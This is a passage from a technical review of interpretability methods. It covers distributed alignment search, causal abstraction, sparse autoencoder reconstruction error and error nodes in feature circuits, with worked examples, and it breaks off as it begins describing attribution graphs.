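The random-weight experiment favours them, at least on the question a circuit researcher would ask. The layer 8 block may contain two cancelling signals, but the same is true of a block that has learned nothing. The patch's success therefore can't support the claim that GPT-2 uses this block to pass on the order of the names. The reply doesn't discuss this experiment.

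The reply's criticism of the factual experiments is sound as advice about how to use DAS. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper. In that version, which has the same title, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

### Activations that no prompt produces

The dormant unit in the toy network reached a value that no input gives it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a model's activations on some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of the activation at (1, 0) with the second coordinate of the one at (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove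 that this kind of patching eventually produces points outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also found that three common methods, including DAS and sparse autoencoder reconstruction, produce activations that differ from natural ones.

Grant and colleagues, including Christopher Potts, who also signed the reply, distinguish harmless departures from pernicious ones rather than conclude that these methods are invalid. They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour that the test doesn't measure. Whether a departure is harmless can also depend on the claim being tested. In the toy network, the patch is evidence that the direction can control the output, but not that the network normally uses it.

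In a real model nobody knows which successes are genuine, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, but some interventions activate them. Switching them off shows whether a success depended on them. In one task the model chooses "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". When they trained DAS on models with three of the four kinds of pathway, between 81% and 100% of its successes on this task came mainly through the planted pathway rather than the model's own mechanism. In GPT-2 small, DAS mostly did not use the pathways on subject–verb agreement, where the natural signal is strong.

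On the he/she task, the successes that depended on a planted pathway lay closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did, by two common measures. Distrusting patched activations that lie far from natural ones would therefore have cast more doubt on the genuine successes than on the false ones. Liu and Chen got better results by rerunning each intervention with later neurons held within the ranges they take on ordinary prompts that produce the same answer, and measuring how much of the model's preference disappeared. This separated genuine successes from false ones well when individual neurons had left their usual range. It was unreliable for the fourth kind of pathway, where every neuron stays in range and only the combination is unnatural.

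In unmodified models, the check flagged at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry the main signal, the check flagged about 30% of successes on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, though they call these only candidates. The low figure for standard interventions could miss false successes of the fourth kind, because the check caught at most 2.6% of those in the models with planted pathways, compared with 80–94% of the visible kinds. All of these interventions were also on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as the safer place to intervene. The low figure supports their advice but doesn't measure how common misleading directions are inside MLP blocks.

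### When the translation can be anything

DAS belongs to a wider approach called causal abstraction. To claim that a network implements an algorithm, a researcher supplies an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. She then checks that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as changing the matching part of the network. The definition of causal abstraction allows nonlinear maps, but researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions, such as the rotation DAS learns, because they think networks encode features linearly.

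Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction on the map, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. Roughly, a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm itself. A claim tested this way could never fail, so passing would be no evidence for it. The test therefore needs an assumption about how the network encodes information. But once the assumption of linearity is dropped, Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how much complexity in the map is acceptable for a given gain in accuracy.

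The MLP direction in GPT-2 shows that requiring a map to be linear isn't restrictive enough, since a linear search succeeded even on random weights. That experiment suggests a control for more flexible maps. A researcher could fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If it matches the algorithm about as well there, she should attribute the match to the map rather than to the network.

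## Whether sparse autoencoder error comes from the tool or from the model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also translates a network's activations, but it leaves out part of almost every activation. In the bracket example, A1 was the assumption that the dictionary has the right features, and A2 was that nothing relevant lies in the reconstruction error. Suppose the researcher finds that this error is responsible for her circuit's 30% result. She still doesn't know what the error contains. It may contain something that the model uses and the dictionary lacks, like the second copy of the bracket information, in which case her circuit is missing a part. Or it may be a by-product of the autoencoder, which has the right features but computes how active they are incorrectly, in which case her circuit may be complete and she needs a better dictionary.

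Researchers use the term "dark matter" for the part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Since 2024, several have tried to work out how much of it comes from the model rather than from the autoencoder.

### Reconstruction errors compared with random ones

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether sparse autoencoder errors behave like random noise. If they do, replacing an activation with its reconstruction should disturb the model about as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee tried both on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, over 2 million tokens, using sparse autoencoders that Joseph Bloom had released. He measured the effect on the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Depending on the layer, the KL divergence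 was about 2 to 4.5 times as large for the reconstruction as for the random change.

Several controls ruled out simple explanations. Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but shortening an activation without changing its direction had almost no effect, and stretching the reconstruction to the right length didn't help. Gurnee also replaced the activation at only one token, in case the autoencoder's errors on neighbouring tokens were related and built up over the text, and the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage as a random vector. The whole distribution had shifted, so a few extreme cases didn't account for the average. The gap was smaller for dictionaries trained on the outputs of attention heads, where the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

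Gurnee called the errors pathological, which suggests that the autoencoder is at fault, but was unsure of the cause. The first possibility Gurnee listed was that the random vector is a bad baseline. Others included too little training, features that are active too often to suit a sparse dictionary, features that aren't linear, and some quirk of GPT-2. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) recall in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the result puzzled other researchers.

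### The baseline was also an assumption

Comparing a sparse autoencoder's error with a random vector of the same size assumes that the random vector is a fair standard. But a model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while a random vector spreads its length evenly over all of them.

Suppose the later layers use only half of the dimensions, and the reconstruction error lies entirely in that half. On average, only half of the random vector's squared length falls there. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change's length, so the reconstruction would cause twice as much KL divergence as the random vector even if nothing were wrong with the reconstruction. This effect could produce a ratio of 4.5 only if the later layers used just 170 or so of the model's 768 dimensions.

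Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, generated random activations that were more realistic because they had the same average and pattern of variation as real ones. They moved a real activation towards either another real activation or a random one, and found that the model's output changed sooner when the target was real. They didn't insert SAE reconstructions, so the experiment didn't test Gurnee's gap, but it suggested how to build a fairer baseline.

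Lee and Heimersheim then found a flaw in this experiment too. It moved an activation *x* toward another activation *y*, along the direction *y* − *x*. A step in that direction adds some of *y* but also removes some of *x*, and the removal may be the main reason the output changes. They used *y* − *z* instead, the difference between two activations unrelated to *x*, and real and synthetic activations then gave almost the same results. In September 2024 Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post saying that he was less confident in its finding about directions.

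When Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's test with the original baseline, they got the same gap. With the new baselines, the random changes did roughly as much damage as the reconstructions. At layer 6 the two were nearly equal for dictionaries of several sparsities, but the match varied considerably between layers. The forum version of the paper suggests that the baseline, the autoencoders, or something unusual about particular layers could explain the variation. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) slightly overstates the result by saying that the effect disappears with the new baseline.

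So most of the anomaly depended on an auxiliary assumption of the test that revealed it. Blaming the baseline wasn't ad hoc, because that explanation predicted the gap would shrink once the random changes were distributed like real activations, and the gap did shrink.

The autoencoder may still be at fault, however. Its reconstructions do as much damage as before, and only the baseline for comparison has changed. If activations are sums of features, as Lee and Heimersheim assume when they justify the baseline, then the difference between two activations, *y* − *z*, is also a sum of features, some with negative strengths, rather than harmless noise. An error that affects the model like such a difference might consist of features missing from the dictionary. It might equally consist of features that are in the dictionary but to which the autoencoder assigns the wrong strength, since those errors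 also lie along feature directions.

One commenter had taken Gurnee's gap as a good sign, but Gurnee's results at single tokens count against the reasoning. The argument was that if later layers are insensitive to small changes in each direction they read, an error along a few true feature directions should do more harm than a random vector, which changes all the directions slightly. Almost every reconstruction should then be much worse than a random vector. When Gurnee compared reconstructions at single tokens with 500 random vectors each, some were far worse but many were about average.

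The size of an error is also a poor guide to its importance. End-to-end SAEs learn to preserve the model's output rather than the activation itself, and their reconstruction errors are large but change the predictions little. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations at layer 6 along these error directions and saw little response up to a distance of about 50, then a sharp rise. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. They suspect that these autoencoders exploit directions outside the usual range of activations. If so, a small effect on the output doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the model's features.

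### A fault in training

In one case the error clearly came from the tool. Bloom had trained the GPT-2 sparse autoencoders on texts of 128 tokens. Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, ran them on texts of 1,024 tokens. Beyond position 128, the reconstruction error and the number of active features both rose sharply, especially in the early layers. The average norm of the activations barely changed with position, so there was no comparable break in the model itself.

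Gurnee's sequences were 128 tokens long, so this fault can't explain the gap. But a researcher who used these dictionaries to test a correct circuit on longer prompts could easily have seen it fail. Anders and Bloom think training on longer texts would probably solve the problem, although they can't rule out that long texts are inherently harder for sparse autoencoders.

### Predicting the error from the activation

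Engels and colleagues looked at the error directly and asked how much of it they could predict from the activation. They fitted a linear map *B* that brings *Bx* as close as possible to the error on activation *x* (a constant term is left out here for simplicity):

*x* = SAE(*x*) + *Bx* + remainder

They call *Bx* the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. Most of their experiments use dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a published collection for Google's Gemma 2 9B, on activations from layer 20 of that model, which have 3,584 numbers each. They fitted the map on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others.

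The map predicted between 30% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary, or about half according to the paper's summary. A separate linear fit predicted 86% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. When a small dictionary reconstructed a token badly, a large one usually did too.

Error that is linear in *x* suggests that the dictionary is missing features. If it lacks a feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others, the error contains exactly the part of *x* along that direction, which a linear map can compute perfectly. The cosine similarity between *Bx* and *x* was about 0.5. It would be near 1 if *B* only corrected the length of the reconstructions, which are about 10% too short.

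Among dictionaries that use about the same number of features per token, the nonlinear error, which the linear map does not predict, was a roughly constant share of the activations' variance, however many features the dictionary contained. For example, if a small dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and the map predicts half of that, the nonlinear error is 15%. A larger dictionary might leave only 25% unexplained, but if the map predicts two fifths of that, the nonlinear error is still 15%. If this pattern continues, adding features will remove only the linear error. Allowing more features to be active at once reduced the nonlinear error, but it also makes the description less sparse and so harder to interpret.

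### Linear does not mean real

Attributing the linear error to the model and the nonlinear error to the autoencoder is only roughly right, and two small calculations show why.

Suppose a dictionary has a feature whose strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and the autoencoder treats every strength below 1 as zero. (The Gemma Scope autoencoders do use thresholds.) All of the resulting error comes from the tool, but the best linear prediction from the feature's strength still captures 20% of the error's variance, and that share would count as linear.

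Suppose a model packs three features into two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart, and their strengths vary independently with equal variance. The dictionary captures two of them perfectly and lacks the third, so the error consists entirely of a real feature. But the activation has only two numbers, too few to recover three strengths, so the best linear map from the activation to the error predicts only two thirds of the error's variance. The other third would count as nonlinear, although none of it comes from the tool.

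The second case matters because researchers think that language models also represent more features than they have dimensions. Engels and colleagues note that a linear map may recover only part of the missing features if these overlap with the learned ones, and that it may also pick up some of the autoencoder's own error.

### How the two parts differ

Engels and colleagues ran several tests to check whether the split is meaningful. One measures how well a linear formula predicts the squared length of an activation. Suppose an activation is the sum of two features at right angles, each either off or on, with strengths 2 and 3 when on. Its squared length is 0, 4, 9 or 13, and a linear formula that adds 4 for the first feature and 9 for the second is always right. Linear prediction was almost perfect for Gemma's full activations but notably less accurate for the nonlinear error, which suggests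 that this error isn't mostly a sparse sum of nearly independent directions. Real features that overlap or vary a lot in strength could also produce this result.

They also trained a new sparse autoencoder on each part of the error from a dictionary whose error was about half linear and half nonlinear. The new autoencoders left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear part and 59% in the nonlinear part. A language model then labelled the new features and used the labels to predict where they would activate. It did about five percentage points better on features from the linear part. These differences are in the expected direction but small. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part still explained about two fifths of the variance in that supposedly unlearnable part, and its features were nearly as easy to label.

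Knowing the size of a small dictionary's nonlinear error, in addition to its total error, slightly improved predictions of a larger dictionary's error, reducing the unexplained variance by up to 5%. This fits the finding that the nonlinear part persists as dictionaries grow.

In the test most relevant to circuits, Engels and colleagues inserted the autoencoder's reconstruction into the model, put back the linear and nonlinear parts of the error one at a time, and measured the effect on the model's predictions. Each part restored about as much of the lost performance as its size would suggest, with the linear part perhaps restoring slightly more. A researcher therefore can't ignore the nonlinear part as noise. But the test doesn't show whether that part is information the model needs or a mistake the autoencoder made, because putting it back would improve the predictions in either case, by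 restoring the information or by cancelling the mistake.

They also tried to reduce the nonlinear part of the error, which gives better evidence about its cause. They kept the dictionary's directions and the number of active features the same, but replaced the autoencoder's quick estimate of each feature's strength with a slower search. If the quick estimates were the main cause, the nonlinear error should have fallen. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so the estimates are probably not the main cause. The cause could still be the dictionary's directions, its limit on active features, or the model itself.

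Engels and colleagues could predict more of the error, up to about 10% of the total, from the reconstructions of the components that feed into layer 20. This part is easier to blame on what the layer 20 dictionary leaves out, since a dictionary earlier in the model had already captured information that predicts it.

### Whether the autoencoder "introduced" the remainder

The 2024 version of the paper goes further than the tests. It divides the error into three parts:

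error = features not yet learned + dense part + introduced error

The dense part is whatever in the activation isn't a sparse sum of features, such as noise or nonlinear structure. Introduced error is what the autoencoder adds when it gets the directions or strengths of learned features wrong. On this account, the linear error consists mostly of the first two parts, and the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error. In the abstract, the authors postulate introduced error as a new type of error.

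The journal version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, moves this account to an appendix and presents it as a possible explanation of the difference between the linear and nonlinear parts. This more cautious treatment fits the evidence better, because the tests show that the two parts differ but not that the autoencoder created the nonlinear part.

Engels and colleagues tested the explanation most directly on data for which they knew the answer. They treated the autoencoder's reconstructions as if they were activations, passed them through the autoencoder again, and added noise at chosen points. The method separated the two sources of error well. Its estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with noise added to the output and 0.14 with noise added to the input, while its estimate of the dense part had correlations of 0.10 and 0.98, respectively.

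However, the method failed when they built the artificial activations from random directions instead of the dictionary's own. The sum of the reconstruction and the linear prediction should have explained the same share of the variance no matter how many features they removed, but it didn't, even without noise. The method therefore seems to work if the model's true features are arranged like those in the dictionary. Nobody knows whether they are, and a researcher who doubts the dictionary can't assume so.

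A comment on the post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* takes up the stronger interpretation, summarising the paper's hypothesis as saying that the linear part of the error consists of unlearned features and the nonlinear part consists of errors introduced by the autoencoder. The commenter suggests testing whether restoring the linear or the nonlinear part accounts for the effects of restoring the whole error. If only the nonlinear part mattered, the commenter writes, the reason that error matters would be "pretty boring".

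### Narrower dictionaries

If the linear error consists of features the dictionary had no room for, a dictionary with less to cover should leave less of it. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, tested this by training autoencoders on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, at the same layer of Gemma 2, and comparing them with the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries. The medical dictionaries explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance and left less error overall, including less linear error.

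This supports the idea that much of the linear error consists of missing features, because the prediction could have failed. O'Neill and colleagues also conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires, but this doesn't follow, because some error remains and nobody has shown that it contains no features. It's also unclear how much such a dictionary would help with a circuit like the bracket one, which the model uses in many kinds of text.

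They also recount an example from Anthropic in which a dictionary's gaps are visible without analyzing its error. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but a dictionary with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. The model's answers show that it contains information about the others. It might represent some of them through combinations of other features rather than with one feature each, but either way a researcher looking for a borough feature could fail to find it.

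A dictionary can also contain a feature that doesn't activate in every case where it should. This happens in feature absorption, where a more specific feature activates in place of a general one. If a feature for brackets in citations absorbed part of the general feature "inside round brackets", a circuit that contained only the general feature would fail on citations. Measuring the error couldn't reveal this failure of A1.

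### Different dictionaries for the same model

A seed sets the random numbers from which an autoencoder's training starts. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same model and data, but from different seeds, learn substantially different features. These differences must come from the autoencoders' training rather than from the model.

Two dictionaries can disagree substantially even if every feature in both is real. Suppose a model has 160,000 features, and each dictionary finds 16,000 of them at random. On average, the dictionaries would share only 10% of their features. But if every dictionary found the most common features first, as Engels and colleagues assume in their account of the error, two large dictionaries should agree except on the rarest features they include. Substantial disagreement counts against that assumption. It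 also means that a feature's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence of its absence from the model.

A researcher can check whether the dictionary is at fault by training a second one from a different seed and repeating the circuit test. If the bracket circuit scores 30% with features from the first dictionary and 85% with matching features from the second, she has good reason to blame the first dictionary. Two low scores would be less informative, because both dictionaries could share a weakness that comes from the method.

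*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a reason to expect sparse autoencoders to share weaknesses. In an experiment on artificial data with known features, autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. The conference version specifies that three of four leading designs recovered between 7% and 9%. On real activations, dictionaries with partly random directions or activation patterns were about as interpretable as fully trained ones. This resembles the earlier result for BERT, where annotators found as many patterns in random directions as in neurons.

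Artificial features may be harder or easier to recover than those of a real model, as the failed experiment with random directions suggests, so the 9% isn't an estimate for Gemma or GPT-2. But it shows that A1 can be badly wrong even when the reconstruction looks good. Reducing the error checks only part of A2 and leaves A1 untested, so it doesn't show that the dictionary is reliable.

### Which explanation each result favours

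| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Reconstructions do more damage than random vectors | Neither, since most of the gap depended on the baseline |
| GPT-2 dictionaries fail beyond 128 tokens | A fault of the tool |
| A linear map predicts about half of the error | Mostly features that the dictionary lacks |
| The nonlinear part stays constant as dictionaries grow | A limit of sparse dictionaries, or dense structure in the model |
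| A better estimate of strengths barely reduces the nonlinear part | Some cause other than the quick estimates |
| Medical dictionaries leave less linear error | Features that the general dictionary lacks |
| Different seeds give different features | Choices made in training, though the features may still be real |
| Autoencoders miss most known features in artificial data | A fault of the tool that the error doesn't reveal |

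The evidence is strongest that missing features cause some of the linear error, and the origin of the nonlinear error remains open. The bracket researcher can therefore start by putting back only the linear error, with *B* fitted on other text. If her circuit's score rises from 30% to around 80%, she should suspect a missing feature and look for a direction in the linear error that differs between round and square brackets. She can then test that direction by patching it alone. If only the nonlinear error restores the score, she can conclude that A2 was false, but she can't yet tell whether her circuit lacks a part or her dictionary has distorted one.

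## Error nodes in the subject–verb agreement circuit

If the bracket researcher suspects the reconstruction error, she can put it back and see whether her circuit recovers. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built this step into their method in *Sparse Feature Circuits* by treating the error as a component of the network, called an error node, which can belong to a circuit just as a feature can. A researcher can then test the assumption that nothing relevant lies in the error (A2) by removing the error nodes and measuring the damage. Removing them from the subject–verb agreement circuit did severe damage, and the reason is still unclear.

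### Features and errors as nodes

Marks and colleagues studied Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention layers and MLP blocks. They rewrote each activation as a sum of features plus the SAE's error. This sum equals the activation exactly, so the rewriting doesn't change the model's outputs. Each feature and each error is a separate node at each token position. A feature node is a single number, while an error node in Pythia-70M is a list of 512 numbers.

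The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The measure *m* is the log probability of one verb form minus that of the other. Copying a node's value from one prompt into the other would show how much the node matters, but this takes a separate run for every node. Marks and colleagues estimate the effect from gradients instead:

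estimated effect = gradient of *m* at the node × (value on the other prompt − value on this one)

Suppose a feature for plural subjects has strength 0 on "The teacher" and 2 on "The teachers", and *m* rises by 0.6 per unit of strength. The estimated effect is then 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. For an error node, Marks and colleagues do the same multiplication for each of its 512 numbers and sum the products. The estimate is too low in some early parts of the network, where the gradient changes between the two values, so they average the gradient over ten points between them. They keep every node whose average effect exceeds a threshold in either direction, then select edges in a similar way.

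The error is defined as the part of the activation that the features leave out. Raising a feature slightly therefore lowers the error by the same amount and leaves the activation unchanged, which would make every feature's gradient zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by holding the error fixed while they vary the features. This convention is sensible, but the division between features and error comes from the dictionary and may not exist in the model itself.

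### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

Marks and colleagues compute faithfulness with the formula from the bracket example:

*F* = (*m*(C) − *m*(∅)) ÷ (*m*(M) − *m*(∅))

Here C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average over the dataset at that token position. Averaging removes the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Marks and colleagues test on new pairs of prompts. They evaluate only the later two thirds of the circuit, because early parts tend to respond to particular words, which differ in the new pairs.

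The study used four sentence types. The simplest is "The parents", and the others add a phrase or clause, as in "The secretaries near the cars" or "The athlete that the managers like".

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that explain most of the performance | About 100 | About 500 |
| Neurons needed to explain half of it | About 1,500 | About 50,000 |
| Nodes in the circuit they interpreted by hand | 86 | 223 |
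| Faithfulness of that circuit | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The first two rows average over all four sentence types, and the last two cover only sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb. In the circuit for these sentences, some features detect the subject's number and others detect where the clause begins and ends. The model then moves the information about number to the end of the clause, where other features promote the matching verb form. Gemma also has features that track a noun phrase's number until the phrase ends. This algorithm is easy to understand, but the circuit accounts for only about a fifth of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues kept the circuit small so that they could label every node.

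The score also depends on how researchers choose the nodes. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a method that learns which features to keep instead of ranking them by gradient estimates. One of its circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. That result isn't directly comparable because the method uses autoencoders at only some layers of the residual stream. Still, a low score for a circuit chosen by gradients may partly reflect a poor choice of nodes.

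The comparison favours features over neurons less clearly than the table suggests, because an error node is far larger than a neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* studies the same agreement tasks and concludes that circuits made of neurons can be sparse too. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* also uses neurons, together with one attention head that carries the subject's number to the verb's position in Pythia-1B. Its researchers don't call that circuit complete, since another head and some neurons at prepositions also carry the number. Without a dictionary, reconstruction error can't be blamed for what is missing. But neurons are harder to interpret than features, as Marks and colleagues confirmed by asking crowdworkers to rate both.

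### Removing the error nodes

Marks and colleagues reran the faithfulness test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention layers and MLP blocks did moderate harm, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest score a circuit of any size could reach. *RelP* (2025), which uses a different method to estimate effects, reports the same difference on this task.

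This kind of difference is expected. An MLP block's error involves only what that block adds, and the residual stream still carries what earlier layers wrote. An error in the residual stream includes anything the dictionary misses from all earlier layers. If a researcher removes this error at every layer, the missed information has no other path to the output.

The lower ceiling shows that A2 is false for these dictionaries, because adding more features doesn't make up for the missing errors. The errors also have a large effect for their size. In the first version of the paper, Marks and colleagues (2024) reported that the errors account for 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations.

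The error nodes can't do the task alone, however. When Marks and colleagues ablated a few important nodes from the circuit, the model lost the ability to choose the right verb form, even though they left every error node in place. The features also fail without the errors, so together they resemble an AND gate. If the errors provided an independent second route, the model would have kept this ability without those features.

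### Prompts on which the model is unsure

In 2025 a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, looked more closely at the error nodes in Gemma-2-2B. Their post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* presents the work as preliminary and partial. Using the relative-clause sentences, they confirmed that removing residual-stream errors did the most damage. When they calculated *F* separately for each prompt, many scores fell far outside the 0 to 1 range.

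Most of these came from prompts on which the full model barely preferred either verb form. The fully ablated model has no strong preference on any prompt, so the denominator, *m*(M) − *m*(∅), was then close to zero, which distorts scores as it did for the indirect-object circuit. Here are three invented prompts, with *m*(∅) at 0.2 on each:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
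| 1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 ÷ 5.0 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 ÷ 4.0 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 |

The mean of the three scores is 2, although the circuit recovers only half of the margin wherever the model has a clear preference.

The team dropped every prompt on which the full model's margin was 4 or less, which left 16,433 of 50,538 prompts. The mean faithfulness of an example circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526. Faithfulness also fell by about 0.3 for circuits of other sizes.

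This doesn't show that the published scores were too high. The team makes no claim about them, mainly because it had chosen its nodes with the simpler gradient estimate rather than the ten-point average. A more important difference here is that Marks and colleagues average *m* over the dataset before they divide, which gives 0.55 instead of 2 for the three invented prompts.

The cut that produced the 0.526 score removed more than the outliers. The extreme scores lay mostly where the model's margin was between −1 and 1, but the cut removed every prompt with a margin up to 4, or two thirds of the data. The two means imply that the dropped prompts had an average score of about 0.98. Some of that may be noise from the outliers. But keeping only prompts with a large margin also makes the denominator of *F* larger, which lowers the score if the circuit's margin doesn't grow in step with the model's.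 For example, if *m*(∅) is zero, a circuit with a constant margin of 3 would score 1 where the model's margin is 3 and 0.5 where it is 6.

The remaining scores fell into two groups, with the circuit working well on about half of the prompts and failing almost completely on the other half. The average of 0.526 doesn't show this split. The model may use another mechanism on the prompts where the circuit failed, which would be a fault of the prompts (A3), or the circuit may lack a part that only those prompts need. A first step would be to check whether the groups differ in something simple, such as whether the subject is singular or plural.

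### Errors as unfinished features

The team based its hypothesis about the errors on the diagram of Gemma's circuit. In a sentence such as "The girl that the assistants hate", the error nodes at the last word have the largest effects. In the early and middle layers, they mainly influence later error nodes. The error node at layer 17 strongly influences a "plural subject" feature in layer 18, which is the most important feature up to that point. After that, the error nodes' effects drop sharply.

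The team proposed that these errors carry intermediate steps in computing the later features. The idea draws on what Anthropic calls cross-layer superposition, in which a model builds up one feature over several layers. An autoencoder trained on a single layer would receive only an unfinished version of the feature. Its dictionary might have no entry for that version, which would then remain in the error.

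If the errors matter only because they help produce the "plural subject" feature, restoring that feature should undo the damage from removing the errors. The team replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their averages in all but the final two layers, then restored the highest-ranked features in certain layers to their values from the normal run.

| Features restored | Faithfulness |
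|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| "Plural subject" in layer 18 | No improvement |
| Top 25 in layer 18 | Up to 0.6 |
| Top 25 in each of layers 18 and 19 | About 0.75 to 0.9, depending on the variant |
| Top 3 in each of layers 16 to 21 | Fully restored |

Restoring the one feature did nothing, so the narrow hypothesis failed. The team then widened it to a larger set of features in layers 18 and 19. As with Redwood's amendments to the induction-head hypothesis, a higher score after the change is weak support, because each step restored more of the original information. By layer 21, a handful of features may encode whether the subject is singular or plural, in which case resetting them would give the model the answer regardless of what the errors had contained. The team acknowledges that a successful restoration can't prove the hypothesis, because the errors might also affect the output by another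 path.

A separate experiment fits the hypothesis better. When the team removed the errors from four neighbouring layers at a time, without restoring any features, the damage was greatest for layers 14 to 17 and slight from layer 18 onwards. This is expected if the errors stop mattering once the features are complete, although self-repair could be hiding some of the later damage.

The exemption for the final two layers leaves one result unexplained. The team exempted them because features should be fully formed by then, so the hypothesis doesn't apply to those errors. But no set of restored features made up for removing the error in the last layer, so that node must matter for some other reason.

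The errors might also contain complete features that the dictionaries lack. The team considers this less likely because about a dozen dictionaries in a row would have to miss the same features, on a task as common as verb agreement. That argument is only moderately persuasive because dictionaries of the same design may share a weakness.

The hypothesis isn't ad hoc, because the team derived a new prediction from it. A crosscoder, which is a dictionary trained on several layers at once, should be able to follow a feature while the model is still building it. If the hypothesis is right, the strength of such features in the earlier layers should track the importance of the error nodes there, and restoring only those features should repair the damage more efficiently than restoring the top 25. The team tried to train a crosscoder, but too many of its features never activated, so the prediction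 remains untested.

### Information or normal range

The commenter who suggested restoring the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately offered a simpler explanation. A reconstruction without its error may be unlike any activation the later layers received in training, so they fail to compute their usual features. Restoring the error would then help only by returning the activation to its normal range. If the linear part turned out to matter, the commenter added, the intermediate steps might be weak signals spread over several dimensions. Learning such signals would use up several of the autoencoder's dictionary entries and barely improve its reconstruction.

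Taras Kutsyk, the post's lead author, found the simpler explanation plausible but pointed to a result it doesn't easily explain. Copying an error node's value from the prompt with the opposite subject number shifts the model towards the other verb form, as if the error contained information about the subject. The commenter agreed that this result weakens the explanation, though both effects could be present.

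The shift suggests that the errors contain information about number, but this needn't mean that the dictionary lacks a feature. Suppose it has the right plural feature but consistently estimates its strength 20% too low. On plural prompts, the error then contains the remaining 20%, and copying it into a singular prompt pushes the model towards a plural verb. In that case the fault lies with the autoencoder, and the circuit isn't missing a part.

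Testing the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately wouldn't identify its cause, since missing features can leave nonlinear error and faults in the autoencoder can leave linear error. A better experiment would swap errors between prompts. On a prompt with a singular subject, a researcher could keep the reconstruction at the last word and replace the errors in layers 11 to 18, the range the team found most critical, with errors from an unrelated prompt. The unrelated prompt would have a singular subject in half of the trials and a plural subject in the other half.

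If the errors only keep activations within their normal range, errors from singular and plural prompts should restore performance equally well. If the errors carry the subject's number, those from singular prompts should help much more, and those from plural prompts should push the model towards the wrong verb. Combining a reconstruction with another prompt's error may produce an unnatural activation, but this should affect both kinds of replacement about equally.

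If the two halves differ, the researcher could remove each error's component along the directions of the dictionary's number features and repeat the experiment. If the difference disappears, the autoencoder probably had the right features but computed their strength incorrectly. If it remains, the errors contain information about number that those features don't capture, and the circuit is missing a part.

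## Error nodes and the replacement model in Anthropic's attribution graphs

Marks and colleagues used error nodes to make their circuits match the model's activations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied the same idea to every MLP block in a model. They replaced the blocks with a more interpretable network, corrected its errors on one prompt, and graphed how its features produce the next token. The error nodes guarantee that the corrected network gives exactly the same output as the original model, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

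### From a prompt to a graph

A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million features and an error of about 21.7%.

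They build a graph, called an attribution graph, in five steps:

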